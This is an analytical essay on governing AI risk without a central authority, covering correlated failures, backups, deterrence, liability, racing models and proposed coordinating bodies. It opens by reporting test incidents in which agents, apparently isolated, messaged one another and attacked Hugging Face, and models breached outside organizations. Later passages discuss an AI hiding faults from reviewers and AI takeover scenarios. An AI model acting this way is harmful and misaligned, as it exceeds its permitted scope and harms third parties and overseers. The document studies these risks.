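OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity test. The attack lasted from July 11 to 13, 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found on July 20, four days after the disclosure, that its own agents had probably been responsible.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. If so, they were pursuing an aim related to their task, not making a slip like the one at PocketOS or carrying out a plan to seize power. They still did serious harm to an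 organization that had nothing to do with the task.

Anthropic's models breached three organizations during misconfigured tests that dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Harmful software from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed the breaches on July 30, so outsiders may have waited about three months to learn of them.

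Both companies paused some of their work afterwards. The agents were taking tests of their hacking ability, so these incidents are weak evidence about how the same models behave in ordinary jobs. They are better evidence about supervision, because two of the most experienced AI developers failed to keep their own agents inside a test. Better defenses at Hugging Face could have helped, because the agents were outsiders there, but OpenAI needed controls on agents it had started itself.

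### One flaw in a thousand places

At Hugging Face, more than half of the agents took part in the same attack. Copies of one model tend to respond alike, and these copies could also communicate with each other. Organizations that share a model find such correlated failures much harder to cope with than separate ones, even if accidents are no more common on average.

Suppose 1,000 operators, such as hospitals and water companies, each have a 1% chance of a serious AI failure every year. If the failures are independent, there are 10 a year on average. The number typically varies by about three from year to year, and the chance of 100 or more in a year is less than one in 10^62. If all 1,000 operators instead use the same model and the whole 1% comes from one shared flaw, the average is still 10, but each year there is a 99% chance of no failures and a 1% chance that all 1,000 fail together.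 Over fifty years, the chance that this happens at least once is about 40%.

The table also includes a case in which four suppliers each serve 250 operators and each have an independent 1% chance of a flaw.

| Arrangement | Average failures a year | Chance of at least 100 failures in a year | Chance that all 1,000 fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent failures | 10 | Less than 1 in 10^62 | 1 in 10^2000 |
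| Four suppliers | 10 | 3.9% | 1 in 100 million |
| One supplier | 10 | 1% | 1% |

With four suppliers instead of one, a large failure is about four times as likely, but at least 500 operators almost always keep working. Those operators can take in the others' patients or lend them staff. The benefit depends on the suppliers' flaws being independent, and the flaws of AI suppliers may not be. Demski points out that even hundreds of leading AI companies would use similar training methods and data. If half of each supplier's 1% annual chance of failure came from a flaw common to all four, having four suppliers would only halve the chance of total failure, to about 0.5% a year.

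Recovery also gets harder when failures coincide. Suppose the country has 20 repair teams, and each needs two days to restore one operator. They could fix 10 simultaneous failures in two days, but 1,000 would take 100 days. A repair plan that has worked well every year may therefore be a poor guide to how the country would cope with a shared failure.

An outage at a single supplier can already disrupt organizations in many countries. Singh reports in *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities* that the Microsoft outage disrupted government agencies in Australia, Japan and the United States, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. It lasted more than 24 hours. Microsoft could repair its servers centrally, which is much faster than sending teams to every customer, but customers could do little except wait.

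### What hardening can do, and how to check it

Backups, separation between systems and practiced recovery are forms of hardening that limit damage even when a trusted AI system causes it. Railway's off-site copies were meant for disasters such as the loss of a data center, and they worked just as well after an agent deleted the database. Abdelwahab advises making destructive actions slow and recovery fast. A 48-hour delay on deletions helps only if someone reviews the pending deletions in that time and the agent can't approve its own request.

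The operator should first list everything each AI agent could change or delete with the passwords and tokens it has or could find on the machines it uses. The operator can then give the agent's credentials to a tester, who tries to do as much damage as possible in a realistic copy of the system. If the tester can destroy both the data and the backups, the backups need credentials that no AI system holds.

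The adviser should also ask the operator to restore a backup while somebody times it. A hospital that can manage on paper for six hours needs its records back within six hours. If the hospital deletes backups after 30 days and a fault goes unnoticed for three months, every remaining copy will contain the damage. The hospital could keep one copy from each month for a year, and test whether its staff can separate good records from bad ones.

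A regulator can look for shared failures by asking every critical operator which AI models and cloud services it depends on, then counting how many operators would stop if one supplier did. Operators should include indirect dependence, because two companies with different AI products may rely on the same model. A planned day without the largest supplier would be a better test than the count. The drill should start with a few volunteer operators that can switch back at once, since a badly run drill could cause the kind of accident it is meant to prevent.

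Misalignment is hard to check for. Backups can restore files, but they can't undo a decision that officials made on an AI's bad advice, and restoring a misaligned system also restores its goals. An adviser can at least find out who would notice misalignment. If the same AI writes the security software, tests it and reads the alarms, nobody would, so different people should check its work with tools it did not build. These reviewers can also plant faults in the software and see whether the AI reports them, though an AI that recognizes the test may report the planted faults and not the ones it introduced.

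## What can be done without a central authority

Many of these precautions need no world authority. A hospital can time its own backups, and one country's regulator can count how many operators depend on the same supplier. A world where nobody can steer AI development as a whole still has courts, insurers, customers and national governments. The strongest argument for such a world is that these actors could deter enough dangerous conduct to keep it uncommon. Defenses would stop most attacks, courts would make companies pay for accidents, companies would watch each other, and AI systems with different owners would keep any one of them from taking over.

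### When cheating stops paying

An intruder inside a network has to go unnoticed at every step, while the defender has to notice only once. David Bianco, a security analyst, called this the "attacker's dilemma", reversing the common saying among security specialists that an attacker has to be lucky only once and a defender every time. If an intrusion takes 20 steps and each has an independent 5% chance of setting off an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm is 64%.

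The same reasoning applies to a company that promises to slow down and secretly keeps training a stronger model. Let G be its gain if nobody notices, F the penalty if somebody does, and p the chance of detection. Cheating pays if

(1 − p) × G > p × F,

so it stops paying once p rises above G/(G + F). If the gain and the penalty are both $10 billion, a detection chance above 50% is enough to deter the company. If the penalty is $40 billion, 20% is enough. Nobody has to rule the world for this to work, but somebody has to be able to impose the penalty.

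Large secrets are hard to keep because many people know them. If 200 employees know about the secret training and each has a 0.5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 63%. If AI does most of the work and only ten people know, the chance falls to 5%, and the penalty would have to be about 19 times the gain to deter the training. Automation could therefore weaken one of the best checks on companies and governments.

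Deterrence also requires knowing whom to punish. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2023) models several possible attackers and a defender who gets only an unreliable signal of who attacked. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others become more aggressive too. Fewer false alarms strengthen deterrence, as does better detection of attacks if it doesn't affect how well the defender can identify the attacker. But if the defender starts to notice attacks it used to miss and often blames the wrong party for them, every attacker may become bolder. After a break-in by AI agents, investigators might know which model the agents ran on but not who was directing them, so unreliable attribution could be common.

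Deterrence depends on an attacker who weighs costs, a victim who survives to respond, and a culprit who can be reached. These conditions might not hold for a superintelligent AI that could invent new weapons or move its resources somewhere nobody could monitor. Penalties also can't deter an accident that nobody foresaw, though they can make a company look harder for possible accidents.

### Making somebody pay

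Liability, the legal duty to pay for damage, gives companies a reason to look for risks. In *d/acc*, Buterin thinks that making users liable creates the best incentives, because users decide what the AI does. Users who had to pay for the damage would prefer tools that keep responding to their instructions over AI that acts independently. Some users are anonymous or too poor to pay for a catastrophe, so he also considers liability for companies that develop AI or offer it as a service.

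His most unusual proposal is to make the owners or operators of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to do catastrophic harm. If a warehouse company never updated its servers and an AI hijacked them to attack a city's water supply, the company would have to pay some of the damages. Every owner of a computer network or a biology laboratory would then have a reason to secure it, so courts could spread defensive hardening without a government program. But a small clinic with old computers might be unable to afford either the repairs or the damages. It might also buy an automated security system with deep access to its machines, which would add the risk of an accident caused by a trusted system.

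The main weakness of liability is that a company cannot pay more than it is worth. A firm worth $50 billion that risks causing $10 trillion of harm could pay for at most 0.5% of it. If the chance of the disaster is 1% a year, the expected harm is $100 billion a year, but the firm's expected loss is only $500 million a year. A safety measure that removed the danger for $2 billion a year would prevent expected harm worth 50 times its cost, but the firm would lose money by paying for it.

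Courts could close some of this gap by charging firms for near misses. If one in every 1,000 serious break-ins by AI agents led to the $10 trillion disaster, charging $10 billion for each break-in would match the expected harm, and the firm could afford to pay at least once. But the firm would have a strong reason to hide break-ins, so the charge would work only if they were likely to be detected.

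Liability does not reach militaries and other actors above the law, and it may weaken with time. Buterin expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do now, and by then there may be no large company to sue.

### Ostrom's conditions for a commons

A pasture open to everybody tends to get overgrazed, because each herder gains from adding a cow and all of them share the damage. The race between AI companies has the same structure, except that the shared resource is the world's limited ability to absorb danger. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that people who share a resource often solve this problem themselves. In one set of cases she describes, 18 of 25 farmer-run irrigation systems performed well. In another, 33 of 44 groups of coastal fishers had made informal rules about who could fish where and how.

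Ostrom identified conditions that were common to lasting arrangements but missing from failed ones. A later review of more than 100 studies found that about two thirds supported her conditions. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies them to AI, arguing that private ownership and top-down regulation are not the only ways to prevent a free-for-all. The table applies the same conditions to the race between companies.

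| Ostrom's condition | Does the race between AI companies meet it? |
| --- | --- |
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | Partly, because few companies can train the most capable models, but cheaper computing will admit more |
| Rules that suit the place, with costs in proportion to benefits | No, because the winner keeps most of the gain and everybody shares the danger |
| Most people affected can help change the rules | No, because nearly everybody is affected and a few companies decide |
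| Monitors who answer to the users | Partly, because companies can admit outside evaluators but can also hide unreleased models |
| Penalties that start small and rise with repeated violations | Possible for broken promises |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Possible within a country, much harder between rival states |
| A government that lets users make their own rules | Uncertain, because competition law may restrict agreements between rivals |
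| Several layers of rules for large systems | Possible within a country, but no layer connects rival states |

The successful groups Ostrom studied used mild penalties, although game theorists had often assumed that groups needed to threaten to end cooperation forever after one violation. Mild penalties worked because a fishery usually recovers from one season of overfishing. AI companies could use them for small violations, perhaps by publicizing a company's first violation and canceling contracts after its third. They could not rely on mild penalties where one violation might cause a catastrophe.

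Communication also matters. In a laboratory version of the pasture problem, eight people decided how much to put into a shared resource. The group would have done best by putting in 36 tokens in total, and theory predicted 64 if each person looked after only their own interests. People who could not coordinate put in even more. Leaders of AI companies know each other and can talk, so they start from a better position than those participants did, though rival armies may not have this advantage.

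### Many AIs instead of one

Even if AI companies fail to restrain themselves, competition among them might limit what any one company's AI can do. The AI researcher Beren Millidge cautiously expects a future in which many AIs of roughly similar power compete and cooperate, rather than one in which a single AI controls everything. Today's leading companies are close together, and training a new model takes months, so a leader might complete only a few rounds of self-improvement before its rivals caught up. Weaker AIs could also form alliances against the strongest, as players do in multiplayer strategy games.

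In Millidge's view, having many AIs would give people more chances to learn. The makers of a single AI that will control the future have to get its goals right the first time, whereas with many AIs, people could discover a mistake in an early one and correct it in later ones. One misaligned AI also need not be a catastrophe if attack is not much easier than defense and enough of the other AIs are aligned, just as societies survive having some criminals.

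*The Polarity Problem* also suggests that several superintelligences are probably safer than one, because people are less likely to be disempowered. Its models depend on how long an attack takes to develop, how long a defense takes, and how far the defender is behind. If an attack takes six months and a defense takes three, a defender two months behind would be ready after five months, in time for the attack, but one four months behind would be a month late. Hardening shortens the time a defense takes, so it makes a balance among several superintelligences more likely to last.

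Millidge does not claim that a world of many AIs is safe. An AI that devotes some of its effort to helping people may grow more slowly than one that devotes all of it to growth, so competition could gradually favor AIs that neglect people.

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) examines the idea that people might avoid falling behind unaligned AIs if their own AIs could copy any strategy those AIs use. The name comes from a game theory proof that the second player in certain games can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could use it instead. If the assumption holds, people who control 90% of the world's resources should be able to keep about 90% of the influence.

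In the discussion of the essay, the researcher Wei Dai objected that an AI that respects its users' wishes will also respect their mistakes, which puts it at a disadvantage to an unaligned AI. Christiano replied that users could give broad instructions, such as to make money and keep them in control of it. But he shared the worry that people might hand resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. An unaligned AI could also poison the air, a strategy people can't copy because they need to breathe and it doesn't, but good filters would reduce that advantage.

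Strategy-stealing does not protect against a race. If one company gains by cutting its safety work and the others copy it, they are all in more danger.

### Three companies in Gan's model

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026) estimates how much harm racing could do. In its model, three companies go through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses a fixed share of its computing power to use for research into stronger AI. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers. Computing power doubles every six months whatever the companies do.

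A catastrophe can happen because a dangerous AI model is in use or because a company is training a stronger one. Safety research reduces both dangers. In the mathematical model, a year of this research lowers the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. Delaying stronger AI models therefore gives people more time to learn, but it also exposes them to each AI model for longer.

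Gan combines these effects in the "value of a month", V, which is how much one more month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard, H. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Each company's payoff is

e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B).

T is the month in which the company finishes, and r is a discount rate of 0.25% a month, included because the company prefers to finish sooner. B is the company's value without the commercial prize, Π is the prize (three times B), and p is the company's chance of winning it. A catastrophe caused by any company wipes out all three payoffs.

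The companies race for two reasons. The first is the hazard externality, meaning that a company that speeds up puts all three companies' payoffs at risk but counts only its own, a third of the total. The second is the contest for the prize. A one-year lead over two rivals tied with each other raises a company's chance of winning from one third to 55%, but if all three finished a month earlier, nobody's chances would change.

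Under a common rule, the companies would accept another month of delay whenever V was at least r, or 0.25%. For a company on its own, finishing a month sooner is worth r plus κ(N − 1)π/N. N is the number of companies, κ (0.075) measures how much a month's lead improves the odds, and π (0.5) is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The company weighs this gain against the part of the hazard it counts, V/N. Setting the two equal and multiplying by N gives

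V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%.

A racing company therefore refuses a month of delay unless it removes 33 times as much hazard as a common rule would require.

| Arrangement | Share of computing for research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, but speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
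| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Removing the contest first eliminates 63 of the 69 percentage points of risk that separate the race from the common rule. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the risk to 33%, and the contest then accounts for only 39% of the gap. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for about 65%. The two forces reinforce each other, because a company that ignores most of the danger will take more of it for the same prize.

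The results for different numbers of companies seem to conflict with Millidge's case for many AIs. He argues that racing matters less if a small lead can't become permanent control, which in the model means that the prize depends less on speed (a lower κ). Halving κ lowers the risk of the three-company race from 75% to 49%, while doubling it raises the risk to 81%. So having more companies is dangerous if being first still matters a lot, and Millidge's argument depends on it mattering less.

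### One careful company, open findings and audits

If one company alone adopts the research share set by the common rule, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a reduction 27% as large as the rule would achieve if it bound everybody. A voluntary pledge by all three wouldn't last, because each would gain by speeding up again. These pessimistic results come partly from assuming that companies choose a fixed research share and can't respond when a rival changes speed. Fudenberg and Koh found that two firms can sustain restraint without outside enforcement when they can watch and respond to each other.

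Full publication works much better in the model. If every company published its capability findings at once, all three would work from a shared frontier and none could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each company's research would also move the frontier for everybody, so the danger and the benefit of its own speed would shrink in the same proportion. Each company would then weigh danger against benefit as the common rule does, and all three would slow to the coordinated pace without anyone setting a speed limit.

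Real publication would be slower and less complete than the model assumes. A company that publishes six months late keeps a six-month lead, and any company gains by keeping its best finding private. Somebody would have to check what companies publish, which brings back the need for an enforcer. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, and terrorists. Hardening might make publication less dangerous and therefore more practical, which would help slow the race, but only if the defenses keep up with everything the companies publish.

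Under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that leaves companies free to choose their speed, auditors check safety controls. In the model, these audits reduce the risk less than a common rule on speed would, because they don't change what a company gains by being first. If audits led every company to raise its safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power, racing companies would put the remaining 75% into capability research, and the risk would fall from 75% to 53.6%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4.1%.

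If audits instead made safety research 25% more productive, the risk would fall to 63% if the companies kept their old speed. But they would speed up, which would raise the risk to 66% and cancel about a quarter of the reduction.

Still, a fall from 75% to 53.6% is worth having. The fall is slightly larger than one company's restraint achieves, and 53.6% is not far from the 47% under a common rule that allows only a year's delay. But the accord does not require anyone to spend 25% of their computing power on safety, so 53.6% is what audits might achieve at best.

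### How far to trust the numbers

The calibration is illustrative, and its main inputs are assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% are judgments from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing companies put half their computing power into research, then chooses the strength of the contest that makes them do so. The model therefore shows how strong companies' incentives would have to be if they were racing this hard, and what a common rule would then change, but it can't show that they are racing this hard.

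The direction of the model's results is more believable than their size. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, and the contest explains less than half the gap on average. If that risk is below about 11.8%, or the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest produces the assumed race. The model also leaves out the income companies earn from customers during takeoff and most of what people outside the companies would gain or lose. A rule that puts 0.06% of computing power into research and lasts almost six years looks optimal partly because the model includes nobody who is waiting for a cure.

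### The four risks without a ruler

Decentralized remedies such as liability are most useful against accidents. When a trusted system fails in a hospital, for example, the hospital, the supplier and the insurer all lose money, and most failures are small enough for the responsible company to pay for. But liability cannot keep different suppliers' systems from sharing a flaw, or cover a disaster whose damage exceeds what the responsible company can pay.

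Liability could speed up gradual delegation to AI. If an AI makes fewer mistakes than a doctor, a hospital that keeps the doctor may be the one that gets sued. Each patient is better off with the AI, and when people slowly lose influence, there is no individual victim for a court to compensate. Local rules of the kind Ostrom studied look more promising. A medical association could require every member hospital to train enough doctors to work without AI, so that no hospital loses patients by being the only one to do so. Such a rule is weaker when patients or investors can go to a country that doesn't have it.

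Having several centers of power is the obvious protection against value lock-in, since no single ruler can permanently set everyone's values. It does little for the citizens of a dictatorship that nobody can invade and whose police are machines that obey the ruler. The harm is smaller if those citizens can leave, but the ruler has strong reasons to stop them.

| Risk | Best decentralized remedy | Where it fails |
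| --- | --- | --- |
| Competitive races | Companies monitor each other, publish their findings and punish secret development | Progress is easy to hide, foreign rivals stay outside, and one company's restraint removes little of the danger |
| Gradual delegation | Professions and local institutions keep people able to do the work | Refusing AI costs each institution money, while the benefit goes to everybody |
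| Value lock-in | Many states and AI systems of similar power, defenses that ordinary people own, and freedom to leave | Each ruler can still fix values at home, and strong defenses keep outsiders from intervening |
| Accidents from trusted systems | Liability, insurance, tested backups and several independent suppliers | The harm can exceed what a company is worth, suppliers may share a flaw, and militaries escape the courts |

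## What a coordinating actor would have to do

Decentralized remedies fail when someone gains by not taking part. A company can hide its progress, foreign hospitals can dismiss their doctors, and a dictator can ignore other countries' courts. A coordinating actor would have to prevent this by binding several powerful parties to one rule. The actor could be as weak as an association of companies or as strong as a world government, so it helps to define what it must do before choosing its form.

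### Four jobs

To limit a race, a coordinating body has to know how fast developers are going and be able to slow them down. Software is easy to copy and hide, so inspectors would probably get further by counting chips and measuring electricity use. They would also need to see each company's best internal model, because a company can build a secret lead before it releases anything. Someone also has to decide how long a slowdown should last. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the required length of a complete pause is the distance between capability and the safety threshold, divided by the speed at which safety advances. If developers are six months of full-speed work ahead of safety, and safety advances at half that speed, the pause lasts a year. Kokotajlo expects the extra work of aligning an AI to set a company back by more than three months. If a limit holds rivals back for less time than that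 work takes, the careful company would still fall behind.

The body would set floors for human authority to stop gradual delegation from going too far. It might require every hospital to keep enough doctors to work without AI, or every army to have a person approve each attack. A floor lasts only if nobody can profit by going below it. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, addressed this by banning members from importing those chemicals from countries outside the treaty. Members of an AI agreement could likewise refuse to buy services from countries without the floor. Suppose the floor costs a country 0.5% of its GDP, and the country earns 2% of its GDP by selling the affected services to members. It would be better off joining if staying out would lose it more than a quarter of those sales. This works only while most of the large economies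 are members.

Keeping laws and rulers replaceable is the hardest job to give to outsiders, because few governments would let a foreign body check whether they can still lose power. Democracies might accept a narrower version, in which inspectors from one country test whether another's military AI systems would obey a newly elected government. Dictatorships would refuse, so the requirement applies mostly to the coordinating actor itself, whose members must remain able to dismiss it.

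Collecting accident reports is one of a coordinating actor's easier tasks, since nearly everyone benefits. Suppose a flaw in a widely used model causes one accident a year for every 500 hospitals that rely on it. A country with 100 such hospitals would wait five years on average for its first case, while ten such countries pooling their reports would see two cases a year. The coordinating actor could then use the reports to write standards. It would have to protect those who report, because a company that expects a lawsuit will hide its near misses.

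### Would obedient AI make the jobs unnecessary?

Some AI safety researchers think that even if developers learned to build AI that reliably does what its owner asks, disaster would still be likely if nobody controlled who had it. They expect the first very capable systems to obey particular people, partly because that is easier to build than an AI that cares about everybody, and partly because the people in charge like having power. The people controlling those systems probably wouldn't use their lead to stop others from building their own. If AI improves over years rather than days, stopping rivals would take sabotage and constant monitoring, which could fail or start a nuclear war.

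Without coordination, capable AI would spread to more and more owners, until one of them told an AI to hide, improve itself and strike first. Secure networks wouldn't prevent this, because the AI could build its own factories out of sight and wait until it had a weapon that worked. Even owners who preferred peace would have a reason to strike early, because another owner might strike first.

The chance of a strike depends heavily on the number of owners. If each owner has an independent 0.1% chance per year of ordering a strike, the chance of at least one strike in fifty years is 36% with nine owners, the number of states with nuclear weapons today, and above 99% with a hundred.

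Critics reply that the argument is inconsistent. If striking first wins, the first developer could have stopped its rivals, and if stopping rivals is hard, a later surprise attack should be hard too. But an attack can succeed and still be terrible, so decent leaders would keep putting it off and leave it to somebody worse. Critics add that every owner would have an excellent adviser, which could warn that a war would ruin everyone and help negotiate a settlement. But an owner who cared only about controlling the distant future might accept a ruinous war to gain that control.

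The strongest reply is probably that, outside biology, attack may not be so much easier than defense. If hardening makes a first strike likely to fail, fewer owners will try one, and the 0.1% falls. It could also fall as more owners become able to punish an attacker. Nobody knows how far it would fall, so there is still good reason to keep the number of owners small. People who make the argument tend to agree, and hope that a handful of governments will stop the spread together and share the benefits.

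### Promises, standards and inspections

An industry agreement is the least demanding option. Companies could promise to keep to a common pace of development and let outside evaluators check their internal models. This could slow a race among the companies that sign, but it can't bind a newcomer, a foreign rival or a military. Competition law is another obstacle, because an agreement among sellers to hold back better products resembles a cartel and would sometimes count as one.

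A standards body could handle accident reports and define what counts as human oversight. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, writes safety standards but leaves enforcement to countries, which bar airlines they consider unsafe. A standards body needs to verify only reports and test results, but its rules can go out of date quickly. In *d/acc*, Buterin criticizes a proposed California law that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. Soon afterwards, he reports, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model comparable to the best for about $6 million.

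Both options are open to capture, meaning that the regulated companies could shape the rules to suit themselves. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics of the pacing proposals fear government intervention would mainly protect established firms and their profits. A $50 million audit would equal 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion and half of revenue for one that takes in $100 million. Rules could apply only above a certain amount of computing power, which would spare most small firms. A race with fewer serious competitors may also be safer, so a regulator could end up protecting a cartel for the sake of safety.

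A treaty with inspections can reach foreign companies and governments. Suppose the members declare 400 large data centers, and inspectors visit 40 of them at random each month. Inspectors would then have a 34% chance of visiting a center during a secret four-month training run there. If the penalty equals the gain from cheating, deterring it takes a 50% chance of a visit, so inspectors would have to visit 64 centers a month. With a penalty four times the gain, 40 visits a month would be more than enough.

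An inspection regime depends on members declaring every data center and on inspectors recognizing a forbidden training run. Inspectors also learn commercial and military secrets, which makes governments reluctant to admit them. Members can also leave, as North Korea did when it announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, three years before it tested a bomb. If a country left an AI treaty, the other members might have less warning.

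### A switch for the world's computing

If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. A simple version would require owners to register large AI machines and prove where they are. A more advanced version would put a chip in every new industrial-scale AI machine. The chip would let the machine run only if three major international bodies, at least one of them independent of any military, had all signed an approval that week. They could only approve all the machines or none, which would make it hard for a government to exempt its own army. Random inspections would check that the chips were in place. Laptops would be exempt, and developers would lose little until somebody cut the computing power.

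Buterin thinks a year of wartime effort can be worth a hundred years of complacent work. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, a two-year pause with safety advancing at half speed would close a gap equal to one year of full-speed development. It would close less if safety researchers needed the computers that the pause had shut down.

The lock would take time to become useful. If the world's computing power doubles every six months and every new machine has the lock, locked machines would provide 90% of all computing power after about 20 months and 99% after about 40. Buterin also rejects the proposal by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, for the United States to win a decisive lead and then force China to limit its machines. He thinks this would combine the dangers of a race with those of centralization, and wants limits that apply equally to everyone.

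The switch could limit pace in an emergency but does little for the other three jobs. Any one of the three bodies could stop nearly all industrial AI by refusing to sign, and might demand something in exchange for signing. The machines could also stop by accident. If each body has a 0.1% chance of failing to sign in a given week, this would happen in about one year in seven, though a grace period of a few weeks would mostly prevent it. Hospitals and water companies would lose their AI in any real pause, so they would need the same plans for working without it that protect them from accidents.

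### A council of great powers

Buterin prefers defenses that protect potential victims to hunting down every potential attacker, which he thinks requires a dominant power. Kokotajlo agrees when both approaches are possible, but points out that societies use police to deal with murder because giving everybody body armor wouldn't be practical. He thinks less powerful AIs could perhaps be misaligned without disaster, as long as the most powerful ones at any time are aligned. If he is right, a coordinating actor would have to police only the most powerful AIs, which is a much smaller task than policing every computer.

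For this he wants international coordination of AI development, which he compares to the United Nations Security Council. It would be a single authority only in the sense that the Council is one. He thinks it could work even if attack generally beats defense. Such a council could limit the pace of development, demand inspections and perhaps enforce a few minimum standards. It would rely on the great powers' intelligence services as well as its own inspectors.

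Noah Weinberger, a political science student who replied to him, raised the problem of the veto. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each block the Council, and the two that matter most for AI are racing each other. If each of the five independently supported an intervention 80% of the time, all five would support it only 33% of the time. Requiring only four votes would raise that to 74%, but states with nuclear weapons are unlikely to accept being outvoted. When one of the five is breaking the rules, the chance of unanimity is close to zero.

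The effect of a veto depends on what happens when members don't agree. One permanent member of the UN Security Council can block action against a danger, whereas under Buterin's proposal for weekly signatures, one refusal stops the machines. If a council had to renew permission for the largest training runs every few months, any member with a veto could stop them, although a member that was behind in the race might use its veto simply to catch up.

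### One ruler or one decisive act

Bostrom uses the word singleton for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. By his definition, it could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, an AI, or even a set of global norms that enforce themselves. Because a singleton would have no competitors, it could prevent races and set minimum standards that nobody undercuts. To do so, it might have to monitor everybody, at least wherever one person could do enormous harm. But it could not be trusted to keep its own rulers replaceable, since no outside power could remove them. If its soldiers and officials were obedient AIs, it would have removed nearly every cause that has ended regimes so far, and would become the lock-in it was meant to prevent.

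*The Polarity Problem*, by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, argues that having several superintelligent AIs would be better than having one. Suppose each AI has a 10% chance of having values aligned with humanity's. If one defeats all the others, people have a 10% chance of a good outcome. If a large number survive, about a tenth will share human values, and people can also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do.

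How much it helps to have many AIs depends on how many aligned ones people need. If each of 20 AIs independently has a 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 88%. The chance that at least four are aligned is 13%, and the chance that at least ten are is about seven in a million. But companies train their AIs in similar ways, so the AIs' values may not be independent. If all 20 had the same values, the chance of having any aligned AI would be only 10%.

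Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that AIs of similar power might fight long wars in which people die. Suppose the 88% chance of human survival with several such AIs is right, but each year also brings a 2% chance of a war that kills everyone. After about 109 years, the chance that people are still alive is lower than the 10% chance with a single AI. Several powers therefore need some agreement that keeps the peace, even if each is reasonably safe.

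Hardening can't preserve a balance between AIs when one of them is far ahead. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, which assumes that rival AIs can't settle their differences by bargaining, even an instant defense comes too late if the defender is 60 days behind and an attack takes six days. A limit on the speed of AI development might preserve the balance if it kept developers close together.

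The most drastic proposal is a pivotal act, Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for a single step by the first developer of powerful, controllable AI that prevents anyone else from building a dangerous one. It would not require a permanent ruler. The best-known example from Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, is destroying all the advanced chips that AI needs, which he offers as an illustration, not a plan. He expects institutions to act too late. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's reply to Buterin, he notes that even Covid did not lead governments to shut down laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous.

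Critch objects that a company planning such an act would frighten governments and rivals, giving them reason to race it or attack first, and would set its own employees against each other. He adds that the act may not be necessary, because a company with AI powerful enough to destroy the world's chips could use that AI to show governments the danger and let them act openly. Yudkowsky's pessimism about governments is a reasonable answer, but one mistake by the company would be as irreversible as one by the AI it feared, and outsiders could not check the company's judgment beforehand.

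| Body | Jobs it can do | What it has to verify | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Industry agreement | Pace among members, some accident reports | Internal models, through evaluators | Outsiders, secret cheating, cartels |
| Standards body | Accident reports, definitions of floors | Reports and test results | Outdated rules, capture |
| Treaty with inspection | Pace, floors, reports | Data centers, chips, training runs | Withdrawal, undeclared sites |
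| Computing switch | Pace, in an emergency | That large machines have the lock | Accidental stops, blackmail, old or smuggled chips |
| Security Council for AI | Pace, a few floors | Treaty data plus intelligence | Veto |
| Singleton | All except keeping itself replaceable | Potentially everybody | Abuse, permanent rule |
| Pivotal act | Ends the race once | That its own AI is safe, before acting | War, error, rule by one company |

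### Attempts in 2026

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. ANI reported that his essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed placing independent evaluators inside companies, coordinating pace across the industry and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Starting with those tools is sensible, since nobody can enforce a limit without a way to check compliance. No common limit followed, and individual companies made their own decisions to pause later that year.

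The White House Accord of September 29 is an industry agreement hosted by the government. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary promises on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Trump also issued an executive order that day and that his vice president praised working with companies rather than regulating them. However, Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* described Washington as considering whether to give the promises legal force.

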